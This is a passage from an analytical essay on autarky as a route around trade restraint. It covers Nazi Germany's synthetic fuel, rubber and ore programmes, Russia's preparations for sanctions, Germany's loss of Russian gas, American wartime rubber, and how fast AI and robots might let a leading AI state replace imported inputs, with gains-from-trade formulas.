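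| Output in 1936 | 1.4 million tonnes | 700 tonnes | 2.3 million tonnes |
| Output just before the war | 3.1 million tonnes (1939) | 22,000 tonnes (1939) | 3.4 million tonnes (1938) |
| Share imported in 1936 | About 75% | Nearly all | About 70% |
| Share imported in 1939 | 63% | 78% | 45% or more |
| Cost against imports | Several times as much | Higher, mostly because of the electricity | About 1.7 times as much ore for each tonne of iron |

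Germany had little oil but plenty of coal, and its chemists had learned in the early 1920s to turn coal into oil. The main method, hydrogenation, forces hydrogen into coal at 200 to 700 times normal air pressure and 400 to 600 °C. It suited the air force because it could produce aviation petrol, which the rival Fischer-Tropsch process could not.

Synthetic fuel could not compete with imported oil on price. In December 1933 the government guaranteed the chemical company IG Farben a market and a minimum price for synthetic fuel, according to German History in Documents and Images. It also taxed imports, and by December 1936 the tax on petrol was about 271 marks a tonne. *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) reports that imports were still several times cheaper.

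Göring planned ten hydrogenation plants at a cost of 1,150 million marks, but there was not enough steel, labour or private money. In July 1938 the government cut the fuel target by 15%, and output in 1940 was still about 5% below the reduced target. Hitler's eighteen-month deadline passed in early 1938. That year Germany imported about 70% of its oil, according to Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*, which takes its figures from the American survey of wartime bombing. Imports rose from 4.96 to 5.17 million tonnes in 1939 because rearmament raised demand by more than German wells and plants raised output.

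Rubber production started later and grew faster. Mass production of Buna, a synthetic rubber developed by German chemists, began only in 1939. Germany made 22,000 tonnes of it that year and imported 77,000 tonnes of rubber, according to *Did Raw Material Shortages Decide World War Two?* (Schmelzing, 2017). Each tonne of Buna took about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, twice as much as a tonne of aluminium, according to *Results of Germany's four-year plan before the war*, an unsigned Military Review article that cites economics ministry files in a Russian archive. At that rate, replacing those imports with Buna would have used about 3 billion kilowatt-hours, or roughly 5% of Germany's electricity.

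Germany had its own iron ore, but it was poor. Hitler's memorandum gives the iron content of German ore as 26% and of Swedish ore as 45%, so making a tonne of iron took 3.8 tonnes of German ore or 2.2 tonnes of Swedish ore. In March 1937 Göring demanded that the steel companies mine more German ore at a loss. They refused, so the government founded its own company, the Hermann Göring Works, and made the steel companies help pay for it. Output at its main site, Salzgitter, fell below target, according to Schools History's *Goering 4 Year Plan*.

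*Populo Spring 2019* (2019), a student journal, gives a figure of 45% for imported iron ore in 1939, which seems low. Germany imported about 22 million tonnes of ore in 1938 and mined little more than half as much, and the imported ore was richer in iron. The journal may have counted scrap metal as a domestic source of iron.

The contracts that companies signed show which substitutes they expected to survive in an open market. Pfister explains that makers of synthetic fibres took most of the risk because they expected to profit during the autarky drive and after it. IG Farben expected synthetic fuel to be profitable only in the long run, once the world's oil began to run out, so it insisted on guaranteed prices. Companies would run copper mines only if the state paid for the whole investment. The fibre makers were right, and their industry boomed after the war.

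From 1937 more than half of German investment went into industries that the plan supported. Pfister judges the results poor, since the new plants were unproductive and replaced few imports. The results look better in the ministry files cited by Military Review, which record foreign currency savings of 363 million marks in 1937 and 994 million in 1938, with 1,687 million expected in 1939. The total is about 3 billion marks, against 9.5 billion invested, but the savings were growing quickly and many plants were unfinished. The investment made more sense for a government that planned to fight in 1940 or later than a comparison ending in 1939 suggests.

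### Other suppliers

Germany also tried to buy from countries that an enemy navy could not cut off. Between 1929 and 1938 south-eastern Europe's share of German imports rose from 3.8% to 9.8%. Germany became the largest or second-largest trading partner of most countries in the region.

Between 1932 and 1938 the price of German exports relative to imports fell by 21% in trade with Hungary and by 32% in trade with Romania, so Germany had to send more goods for the same amount of grain or oil. These figures cast doubt on Blusiewicz's claim, in *Flucht nach vorn*, that Germany bullied countries such as Romania and Yugoslavia into bad barter deals. Pfister concludes that Germany had little market power over these countries. On Hirschman's theory of influence, though, a large buyer makes its partners dependent by offering generous prices. In any case, the region had oil, grain and bauxite but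 no rubber, and it was too small to replace the rest of the world.

The Soviet Union could supply much more. On 19 August 1939 it signed a credit and trade agreement with Germany, and four days later the two countries signed a non-aggression pact. They made larger trade agreements in February 1940 and January 1941. The Soviet Union sent oil, grain and ores, and it let rubber from East Asia cross its territory by rail. Schmelzing estimates that 23,500 tonnes of rubber reached Germany this way. In return Germany sent machines and weapons and agreed to supply plants for making Buna.

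Germany escaped a possible British blockade by relying on the Soviet Union, a neighbour it intended to attack. According to Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the Soviet Union provided 34% of Germany's imported oil in 1940, 55% of its manganese and 65% of its chrome ore. It could stop these deliveries whenever it chose, and it briefly did so in the summer of 1940, while the two governments quarrelled over Romania and late German shipments.

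Germany's dependence on Soviet supplies did not protect the Soviet Union. Hitler had his generals begin planning the invasion in July 1940, and Germany attacked on 22 June 1941. Soviet trains were still bringing goods across the border in the last hours before the attack. Hitler expected to win quickly and then take the grain and oil without paying for them.

### What Germany still lacked in 1939

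About a third of Germany's raw materials still came from abroad in 1939. Much of this came from its likely enemies. Military Review gives the shares of German imports that came from Britain, France and the United States in 1938:

| Material | Share from the three countries |
| --- | --- |
| Manganese ore | 68% |
| Copper | 62% |
| Rubber | 56% |
| Nickel ore | 51% |
| Iron ore | 34% |
| Oil products | 30% |

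Germany had less fuel in store than its plans required. At the rate it used fuel in 1940, its stocks at the end of 1939 would have lasted about seven months for aviation fuel, but less than two months for motor petrol and about six weeks for diesel (calculated from figures in Panzerworld). The navy's expansion plan would have needed 8 million tonnes of fuel oil and diesel, while the whole country consumed about 6 million tonnes of oil products in 1938, according to *Populo*. Germany's gold and foreign currency reserves had shrunk almost to zero.

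### How shortages affected the timing of the war

In November 1937, at a meeting that Colonel Friedrich Hossbach recorded, Hitler told his military chiefs that Germany could be only partly self-sufficient in raw materials and could not feed itself. Hitler concluded that Germany needed more land and should take it by force by 1943–45 at the latest, because its enemies would catch up in arms after that.

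Germany went to war several years before that deadline. On 22 August 1939 Hitler told his generals that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years. He also said they need not fear a blockade, because the east would supply grain, cattle, coal, lead and zinc. He was using both claims to persuade them, so they are imperfect evidence of what he believed.

Blusiewicz builds on the historian Timothy Mason, who argued in the 1970s that economic strain helped to cause the war. By August 1939, on this account, Germany could cut rearmament sharply, carry on into an inflation crisis, or plunder Poland to keep rearming. In the 1980s, Richard Overy argued against Mason that the government had the economy under control and that Hitler attacked because he expected Britain and France to stay out. Tooze also gives the economy a large role, but he traces the pressure to the arms race. Britain,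 France and the United States were rearming faster, and Germany lacked the steel and foreign currency to keep up, so its chances would only get worse. Tooze's explanation does not depend on a collapse at home, and it fits Hitler's speeches of 1937 and 1939.

The shortages had a clearer effect on where Germany fought. In April 1940 it invaded Norway, partly to protect the route by which Swedish iron ore reached German ports. In 1942 it sent its main offensive towards the Caucasus oilfields. Krammer reports that the fields around Baku produced two and a half times as much oil as all of Axis Europe. German troops never reached Baku, and they lost the smaller Maikop fields before getting much oil from them.

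### Did autarky remove a restraint?

Panzerworld's figures are the best evidence that autarky made it easier for Germany to fight. Oil imports fell by 60% in the first full year of war, from 5.2 million tonnes in 1939 to 2.1 million in 1940. German production of oil from wells and coal rose from 3.1 million to 4.8 million tonnes, and captured stocks added 0.7 million, so total supply fell by only about 8%. Synthetic production kept rising until 1943. Without the plants the government had ordered in the 1930s, the blockade would have hurt Germany much more.

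Rubber supplies held up less well at first. Official records show supply falling from 99,000 tonnes in 1939 to 57,500 in 1940. Schmelzing argues that these records leave out rubber that Germany seized or had made in occupied countries, and puts the total at 88,600 tonnes for 1940 and over 200,000 for 1942. Schmelzing therefore disputes Tooze's view that raw materials were a basic constraint on the German war effort. The estimate may count some rubber twice, because French factories worked partly with Buna, a synthetic rubber, from Germany. If it is roughly right, conquest did more than autarky to solve the rubber problem.

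Germany's fuel and rubber plants had not removed the danger of a blockade by August 1939. The agreement with the Soviet Union did more to reduce it, because it opened a supply route that the British navy could not reach. Germany therefore began the war badly exposed to a blockade, though less so than in 1936. Its leaders judged that they could bear the remaining loss of supplies, and for almost two years they were right.

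### Did the threat of sanctions cause the drive?

Mulder argues that the League of Nations' sanctions contributed to the aggression they were meant to prevent. In Dissent's *The History of Sanctions*, he says that internationalists in the 1920s and 1930s feared that sanctions on a large country were strong enough to provoke a war. On his account, Germany, Italy and Japan sought self-sufficiency partly to protect themselves from sanctions, and then seized territory rich in raw materials because they could not become self-sufficient at home.

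The same threat worked against smaller countries, helping to stop Yugoslavia from advancing into Albania in 1921 and Greece from invading Bulgaria in 1925. Harrison, in *Key issues in economic warfare*, agrees that it worked on smaller powers but failed on Italy and Japan. In the earlier formula, C = (q − p) × L, a credible threat raises q, the chance that a state which defects will lose its supplies, and so increases the restraint at first. But it also gives the state a reason to reduce L, the loss from a cutoff. Unlike Greece, a state with coal, chemists and several years to prepare can do that.

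Mulder's argument fits some German dates better than others. In ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, he dates the announcement of the Four-Year Plan to the spring of 1936, while the League's sanctions on Italy were in force. Hitler actually announced it in September, after the sanctions had ended, though Göring's work on raw materials began in April. The synthetic fuel contract dates from 1933, before the sanctions began. The sanctions may therefore have sped up Germany's drive for self-sufficiency, but they cannot have started it.

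The memory of the First World War better explains Germany's push for self-sufficiency, and it supports Mulder's broader point that economic isolation taught states to prepare for it. Krammer reports that the German military resolved after that war never again to depend on foreign oil. Hitler had wanted to conquer land in eastern Europe since the 1920s, for ideological reasons that did not depend on League policy. Without the League's power to impose sanctions, Germany might have spent less on synthetic fuel, but it would probably still have gone to war.

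### Russia's preparations, 2014 to 2022

After the West first sanctioned Russia for annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia had eight years to prepare for wider sanctions. Unlike Germany, it earned plenty of foreign currency from oil and gas, which helped it increase its reserves from about $360 billion in the spring of 2015 to about $640 billion in February 2022. It also cut the dollar's share of those reserves from over 40% to about 16%, and bought gold and Chinese yuan.

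When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that month, Western governments froze about $300 billion of those reserves, most of it held in euros, dollars and pounds. Moving out of dollars had not helped much, because Europe joined the freeze. The gold in Moscow and the yuan stayed out of Western reach. In 1936 Hitler had likewise objected that a country might not be able to use its foreign reserves in wartime.

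Import substitution worked best for food. Russia banned many Western foods in August 2014, and by 2022 its farms supplied nearly all of its pork and poultry. Import substitution failed more often in industry. Russian car output fell by about two thirds in 2022, and for a time the country's largest carmaker sold cars without airbags because it could not get the parts.

Yet the Russian economy shrank by only one or two per cent that year. Oil prices were high, and Russia found other suppliers, above all China, which provided more than a third of its imports by 2023. Sanctions have made Russia less dependent on the West but more dependent on China, much as Germany came to rely on the Soviet Union. This contradicts the Russian ambassador's claim, mentioned in the CIA's review, that sanctions have only made Russia more independent.

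### What carries over to a leading AI state

The German plan shows that domestic production can be slow to replace imports even when funding is not a constraint and the technology is known. IG Farben was making petrol from coal before Hitler took power, yet six years after he did, Germany still imported most of its oil. An American effort to replace ASML's lithography machines would start further back, because no American company has built a working EUV machine.

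A leading AI state would also face growing demand, as Germany did. German factories made more fuel each year, but Germany still imported more oil because its army and air force were growing too. Similarly, American factories could make far more AI chips without the United States buying fewer from Taiwan, if AI companies keep doubling their computing power. Such a state becomes less vulnerable only when its own output grows faster than its needs.

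The United States is unlikely to face Germany's shortage of foreign currency because it pays for imports in dollars, though foreign suppliers could still refuse to sell to it. It also has the world's strongest navy, and its most important chip suppliers are its allies or partners. China resembles Germany more closely. It imports much of its oil by sea, it has already lost access to the best chipmaking tools, and its government is willing to pay well above the world price for replacements.

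Conquest would be a worse way for a modern leader to secure supplies than it looked to Hitler, because a captured chip factory, unlike an oilfield, soon stops without its foreign suppliers. Minerals are an exception, since an invader can keep running a captured mine.

Other governments could learn more about intentions from Germany's preparations than from an American or Chinese chip programme. A steel industry has no commercial reason to switch to ore with 26% iron when it can buy ore with 45% iron abroad, so building the Hermann Göring Works to use the poorer ore was strong evidence that Germany expected a war or a blockade. A subsidised chip factory in Arizona is much weaker evidence, because the United States would want it whether it planned to bully its suppliers or only feared losing Taiwan's chips in a war someone else started.

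## How fast could AI and robots replace foreign inputs?

After three years of its Four-Year Plan, Germany still imported most of its oil and rubber. A leading AI state might do better if AI systems designed substitutes for its imports and robots built the factories to make them. How much better would depend on how badly the state suffered while it waited, and on how much of the wait was for research and design rather than construction.

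### Why a cheap input can matter so much

Clayton and colleagues used the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily a country can switch between suppliers of the same service. Economists also use it to measure how easily a country can use less of one input by using more of others, such as labour, machines or a different fuel.

Suppose an input accounts for 2% of a country's costs, which is about what the world spends on oil in a normal year as a share of its income. Then half of the supply disappears. A standard formula, which Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, apply to natural gas, gives the fraction of output that remains, Y, when a fraction g of the input is left:

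Y = [0.02 × g^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.98]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.2, the first exponent is −4. A half to the power of −4 is 16, and 2% of 16 is 0.32. Adding 0.98 gives 1.30, and 1.30 to the power of −0.25 is 0.94, so output falls by about 6%. Other values of σ give very different losses:

| σ | Output lost if 20% of the input disappears | Output lost if half disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
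| 0.2 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 39% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% |

(At 1 and 0 the formula breaks down, and the table uses the values it approaches.)

Halving the input causes a loss six times as large at an elasticity of 0.05 as at 0.2, though an engineer might describe both as almost no substitution. The loss can also grow much faster than the shortage. At 0.05, a country that had only a mild recession after a 20% cut would lose more than a third of its output after a 50% cut.

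A factory manager may be right that nothing can replace gas in a particular furnace, but the country can import the goods that the furnace made, or save gas elsewhere and send it to the furnace. Moll and colleagues therefore argue that σ is larger for an economy than for any single process within it.

σ also rises with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. One German glassmaker switched its furnace from gas to oil, but it needed time to convert the equipment. If σ for some input were 0.05 in the first months after a cutoff, 0.2 a few years later and 1 in the long run, the loss from halving the supply would shrink from 39% to 6% and then to 1.4%. AI could weaken the restraint by shortening the time it takes for the loss to fall from 39%, the country's sensitivity, to 1.4%, its vulnerability.

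### Germany without Russian gas

Germany got more than half of its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Two weeks into the war, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated in *What if?* that losing this supply would lower Germany's income by 0.5% to 3%. They assumed that other suppliers could replace only a small part of the loss and that power stations could switch to coal, which left households and industry with 30% less gas. The 3% figure came from a simple model in which, as a precaution, they set σ at 0.1, well below what most studies of gas use had found.

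Martin Brudermüller, who ran the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups predicted losses of 6% to 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work in practice, and the government kept buying Russian gas. Russia itself reduced deliveries from June and stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August.

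| | Forecast by Bachmann and colleagues | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in gas use | 30% | 20% between July 2022 and March 2023 |
| National income | 0.5% to 3% lower than without a cutoff | Grew by almost 2% in 2022, fell by 0.4% in the last quarter, then stagnated |

The pessimists were wrong: industry used 26% less gas, but industrial output fell only slightly. Production of energy-intensive goods such as chemicals, paper and metals dropped by almost 20%, but the factories that use those goods mostly kept running. Spending on gas rose from about 1% of Germany's total spending to about 4%, which also fits a σ that is low but not zero. If nothing could have replaced the gas, its price would have risen far more.

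However, the forecast faced an easier test than it was meant to face. The same simple model implies that a 20% fall in gas use would cost Germany only about 0.7% of its income, too little to distinguish from the effects of the war, inflation and the recovery from the pandemic. And no one can observe how fast Germany would have grown if the gas had kept flowing.

The bigger problem for a state that hopes to make its own inputs is that Germany replaced the lost Russian gas mainly with other imports. The lost gas equalled about 41% of normal use, and extra imports from Norway, the United States, Qatar and others equalled about 34%. Germany produces hardly any gas, and its new terminals for liquefied gas supplied only about 3%, since the first opened in December. Firms also turned to foreign production of goods that take a lot of gas to make. BASF cut its production of ammonia in Germany and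 made more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper. The United States could not turn to other suppliers in this way if it lost ASML's lithography machines.

Good policy helped too. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution by Moll, Schularick, and Zachmann*, points out that such forecasts assume governments leave people a reason to save energy. Germany did so by basing its subsidy on past use. For a household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and now faced a price of 25 cents each, the government paid the difference between 25 cents and 12 cents on 80% of that past use, or €1,040, however much the household used now. If its use stayed the same, its bill fell from €2,500 to €1,460, but it could still save 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it cut. A cap on the price would have weakened that incentive.

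Dependence on Russian gas restrained Germany in the spring of 2022, when many observers thought fear of losing it had softened the country's support for Ukraine. Yet Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have stopped buying in April and still ended the next winter with its gas stores a quarter full. Restraint depends on the loss that leaders expect, and German leaders took their estimate from companies that wanted to keep cheap Russian gas. American chip designers would have the same reason to exaggerate the damage from a break with Taiwan, and their exaggeration might restrain the US government more than the true loss would.

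The lesson could also make governments overconfident. Moll and colleagues suggest applying it to China and Taiwan, since market economies "have a tremendous ability to adapt". A government that relied too heavily on that ability might provoke the makers of advanced chips, expecting to find other suppliers as Germany did.

### American rubber, 1941–45

The United States quickly replaced imported rubber with domestic production during the Second World War. It had bought nearly all its natural rubber abroad, mainly in South-East Asia, and about 70% went into tyres. The economic historian Alexander Field, quoted in Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026), says natural rubber had no good substitute in tyre treads and casings. By April 1942 Japan had cut off the supply, and the United States had about 500,000 tons in stock, less than a year's normal use.

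Almost all the new rubber was GR-S, the American version of Germany's Buna. Figures from PSLC, a teaching site on polymers, show how slowly output started and how fast it then grew:

| Year | GR-S produced (tons) |
| --- | --- |
| 1941 | A few hundred |
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

Germany's output of Buna, a synthetic rubber, had grown much more slowly in the late 1930s. The United States had far more oil, steel and money, and its government took charge of the whole industry. It controlled about 51 plants and aimed for 845,000 tons of annual capacity, and companies shared their patents, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008).

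The country also started with the difficult research already done. Buna, a synthetic rubber, dated from around 1930, and American companies already had small plants and engineering plans. *Technical Reports and Standards*, a guide from the Library of Congress, records that industry and government agreed on a common formula on 26 March 1942, within months of Pearl Harbor. But the country made almost no synthetic rubber in the first year of the war because the full-scale plants had not been built.

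The country got through the shortage by using its rubber stock and driving less. To save tyres, the government's Rubber Survey Committee recommended petrol rationing, a 35 mph speed limit and a cap on yearly mileage. A progress report in Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* gives figures for what must be 1943. Essential needs were 609,000 tons, against 443,000 in stock, 54,000 of expected imports and 254,000 of synthetic rubber. Without the synthetic rubber, supplies would have run out in late October.

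A rich country can replace an import quickly when it already knows how to make the substitute. The United States replaced imported rubber with synthetic rubber about two years after agreeing on a formula. That is short compared with most estimates for chipmaking machines. But Japan could do little more harm by withholding rubber than it had already done, while a leading AI state could lose its lead if it went two years without most of its new chips.

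### Six steps between losing an import and making it

Replacing a complicated import takes several kinds of work, which AI would speed up by different amounts. The table gives invented times for a product about as hard to copy as a very advanced machine tool. The times assume that the country does each step in turn, except for finding raw materials, which it does alongside the other work.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time | Years now | Years with AI |
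| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design knowledge | Calculation, simulation, reading patents and papers | Experiments that test the design | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tacit skill (know-how that nobody has written down) | Spotting patterns in sensor data, guiding novices | Trial and error on real parts | 2 | 1 |
| Tools that make the tools | Designing them, and the software that runs them | Cutting, polishing and assembling them | 2 | 1.5 |
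| Plant construction | Planning, ordering, paperwork | Pouring concrete, delivering equipment | 2 | 1.5 |
| Yield (the share of output that works) | Finding the causes of faults | Running batches through the plant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raw materials | Searching for deposits, designing refineries | Digging, refining, building roads and power lines | Alongside | Alongside |
| **Total** | | | **10** | **5** |

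In this example, AI makes design six times as fast but only halves the total time. Even if design took no time, the project would still take four and a half years. Robots working around the clock might halve the time spent on tools and construction, bringing the total to about three and a half years, but the country would need those robots first.

Improving chip yield mostly involves waiting for results, although it looks like an analytical problem. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced chip factory because it goes through hundreds of operations in sequence. Engineers who need the finished chip to see whether an early change fixed a fault can therefore run only about four rounds of tests a year. AI could choose better changes and test more of them at once, and engineers already save time by using partly finished wafers, but better analysis can't make a wafer move through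 the machines much faster.

How quickly AI could replace tacit skill is harder to judge. Zeiss's ability to polish mirrors for ASML depends partly on its staff and on decades of records that outsiders cannot see. AI systems might rediscover the method from physics and measurements, or a government could steal the records or hire people with the skill, as China has done for its EUV prototype.

A country can also start replacing foreign inputs before anyone cuts it off. If the United States spent five years quietly developing substitutes for ASML's machines while still buying them, it would avoid the shortage. It would have to pay for a duplicate industry, and ASML and the Dutch government would notice some of the work because the project would need some of the same specialists and suppliers.

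### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argue that AI could eventually make all six steps much faster. Factories cannot multiply quickly today because there are not enough workers to staff them. If robots did the work, factories could build robots to staff the next factories, and industry would grow by copying itself. They expect this to happen in three stages:

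| Stage | Who does the physical work | How fast industry grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-directed human labour | People who follow instructions from AI systems | Output rises about tenfold within a few years |
| Robot factories | Robots that AI systems control | The robots and factories double about once a year |
| Nanotechnology | Machines too small to see | The machines double in days or weeks |

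The yearly doubling assumes that AI can do all mental work and that robots' physical abilities stay about the same as those of today's best designs. The last stage is much more speculative, and is based on how fast costs have fallen as industries gained experience and on an analogy with organisms that reproduce quickly.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time by another method. The American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one owns. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the 2017 records to calculate how fast the economy could expand if robots replaced workers and nearly all output went into more machines. It would double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. If half of output were consumed, it would double every 20 months.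 These figures assume no new technology, and Binder expects better methods to make growth faster.

The low cost of robots is much of the reason they could replace foreign inputs quickly. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of labor paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out repairs, power and the cost of running the AI, and assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At a quarter of that speed, the robot would still pay for itself in about six months, so investors would not need the six-week estimate to be right.

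Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because the machine tools needed to build robots are in short supply. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. A leading AI state that lost its imports on the day its AI learned to run robots would therefore wait years before robots could replace much of what it had lost.

Critics point to jobs that robots cannot do. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before running out of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the remaining one. This is a good argument about labour in general, but it assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task. Polishing EUV mirrors, for example, takes skills that cashiers don't have, so adding more cashiers would not help.

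His calculation also does not cover what happens if imports stop. The 2017 records group EUV machines with other chipmaking machines, so the calculation assumes that American industry can make more of them. Binder argues that robots and chips are such a small part of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow growth, and that mining, at about 1% of output, matters even less. The same reasoning explains why Germany's gas cutoff was bearable, and it holds as long as the country can get the input at some price. When σ is low and most of the input is gone, its small share of output no longer protects the economy, as the 39% loss in the earlier table shows.

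Fast growth would also use up stockpiles sooner. If a state stored enough of an imported mineral to last ten years at the current rate, and its industry then doubled its use every year, the stockpile would last about three years.

Forethought's earlier analysis of whether one country could outgrow the rest addresses the same objection, that no country can produce everything it needs. Forethought illustrates this with a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose output still doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, but the missing inputs would slow its growth. Forethought finds a gradual withdrawal from trade more plausible, in which the country's output never falls but grows more slowly than it could have.

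That analysis also gives a reason why AI might at first make a leading state more dependent on foreign factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and AI that cannot do physical work is most valuable to those who have workers and machines. American AI systems might direct workers in an existing German factory to build robots, which would be quicker and cheaper than building a new factory in Ohio. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then start out in Germany. A government could forbid this, but its AI companies would lose most of the money they could earn.

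### What robots could do in 2026

Binder writes that AI is not close to doing everything people do. AI had recently let robots fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, an impressive advance over older machines that could only repeat preprogrammed movements. Building a lithography machine is much harder. Elon Musk, who has promised that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, will do most kinds of work, admitted in January 2026 that it was not yet doing a meaningful amount of work in Tesla's factories.

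The robots are also foreign inputs. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. China installed 54% of them. The United States installed about 6%, most of which came from Japan and Europe. Chinese firms lead in humanoids too. Unitree, the best known, sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, according to Binder. Market researchers estimate that about 13,000 to 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, many of them for research, shows and display. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of a build-up, roughly a thousand times as many.

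Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, estimated in 2025 that the parts for an Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. By Binder's calculation, the more expensive robot would still pay for itself in about six months if it could do a person's job without rest. So the price would not stop an American build-up, but a shortage of parts might. In April 2025 Musk said that China's new controls on magnets had affected the production of Optimus, whose motors need the magnets. If China cut off the magnets during a build-up, the United States would have to replace them using people and existing machines, because it could not build the robots without them.

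China is better placed than the United States on this measure. It makes robots, motors, magnets and batteries in large quantities, and mainly lacks the best chips to run the AI. Running a robot takes far less computing power than training a leading model, so older chips might be good enough for many factory jobs. If AI systems that can direct physical work spread quickly, China could put them into machines sooner than the United States, even if American companies built the first such systems.

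### Have robots reduced trade so far?

In most studies of how ordinary industrial robots affect trade, trade went up. *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, by Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers, compared industries in rich countries that adopted more or fewer robots over two decades. Industries that adopted more robots imported more from poorer countries, and their exports to those countries rose even faster.

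Suppose a car factory spends 60 on foreign parts and 40 on assembly for each car, and robots halve the cost of assembly. The car becomes a fifth cheaper to make. If the factory then sells a quarter more cars, it needs a quarter more foreign parts. Imports fall only if the robots do work that foreigners used to do.

In *Robots and Reshoring*, Marius Faber found that American robots did replace some foreign inputs. He studied Mexican districts whose industries did work for the American market that robots could also do. As American factories installed more robots, these districts exported less and lost jobs. Faber's result and that of Artuc and colleagues can both be right, because a robot that welds in Michigan replaces a welder in Mexico but increases demand for the steel, sensors and chips that go into what it welds.

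Trade in hearing aids grew after their makers switched almost entirely to 3D printing around 2007, although the technology had seemed even more likely to end trade, since a printer could stand next to the customer. Caroline Freund, Alen Mulabdic and Michele Ruta found that this trade rose by roughly 60% more than trade in similar goods over the following decade. Printing made hearing aids cheaper and better, so people bought more of them, and the companies that already led the industry exported more. The study found no sign that printing had moved production back to the buyers, though heavier printed goods might behave differently, because hearing aids are small, light and cheap to ship.

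So far, AI has increased trade. The World Trade Organization found that goods related to AI, such as chips, servers and network equipment, accounted for nearly half of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2025, when trade in them rose by 20% in value. Some of that growth came from companies buying early to avoid American tariffs. Most of the rest probably occurred because the country that builds the most data centres needs the most foreign chips.

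None of these studies covers a country that automated a whole chain of production, from the mine to the finished machine, because no country has done that. The robots in them replaced workers at one stage, and the country still needed inputs from the stages before it. The foreign inputs that matter most to a leading AI state, such as lithography machines, photoresists and refined minerals, come from those earlier stages. Few people work there, and the skills or mineral deposits needed are scarce, so robots that replace assembly workers do almost nothing to reduce the need for these inputs.

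This also makes trade figures a poor warning. A state about to automate a whole supply chain would first have to import machine tools, robots, magnets and chips to build it. Its foreign suppliers would see record orders for several years and might conclude that it needed them more than ever.

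## Could the gains from an AI lead outweigh the trade lost?

A leading AI state that cannot replace its foreign inputs might still give them up if it gained enough by coercing others or breaking an agreement. Its choice would depend on C, the loss it expects from a rupture, and G, its gain from defecting. Economists have measured the loss much more carefully than the gain.

### The loss from giving up all trade

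Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many models of trade lead to the same formula for the gains from trade, or what a country would lose without any:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/θ)

Here λ is the share of the country's spending that goes to domestically produced goods and services. The trade elasticity, θ, is the percentage by which spending on a foreign good falls, relative to spending on domestic goods, when the foreign good's price rises by 1%.

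In the simplest of these models, each country makes one distinct good, and consumers treat the goods as imperfect substitutes. If the price of the home good is fixed, people's incomes are fixed too, and only foreign prices change. The formula then follows in four steps.

1. When a foreign good becomes slightly dearer, real income falls by the price rise times the good's share of spending. If French goods take 2% of spending and their price rises by 1%, consumers are 0.02% poorer.
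2. Consumers switch away from the dearer good. If θ is 5 and spending on French goods has fallen by 5% relative to spending on home goods, French goods must have become 1% dearer. An economist can therefore work out the price changes from the spending shares.
3. The shares always add up to 100%, so the home share gains exactly what the foreign shares lose. When the economist adds up the first two steps over all foreign countries, the separate countries drop out. Real income falls by 1/θ per cent for every 1% rise in λ.
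4. Without trade, λ would be 1. Adding up all the small steps from today's λ to 1 leaves the country with λ^(1/θ) of its income.

In 2000, Americans spent 93% of their money on domestic goods and services. If the trade elasticity, θ, is 5, they would have kept 0.93^(1/5), or 98.6%, of their income without trade, a loss of 1.4%. If θ is 10, the loss is 0.7%. By this measure, giving up all foreign trade would cost the United States less than one ordinary year's growth.

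*The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) applies the formula to newer figures, using estimates of θ from 2 to 12. The median estimate in a large review was 5.

| Country | Loss if θ is 2 | Loss if θ is 5 | Loss if θ is 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (λ of 0.92) | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Belgium (λ of about 0.67) | 18% | 7.7% | 3.3% |

The American loss is small because the country is large and spends most of its money on services, which people rarely buy from abroad.

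### Why key inputs raise the estimate

The simple formula treats all of a country's imports as equally easy to replace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of spending goes on a single kind of machine, that four fifths of these machines come from abroad, and that θ for them is only 1. Losing the foreign machines would then cost 1 − 0.2^0.02, or 3.2% of income. That is more than twice what the simple formula gives for losing all trade, because the formula uses an average θ of 5, while θ is much lower for a few products.

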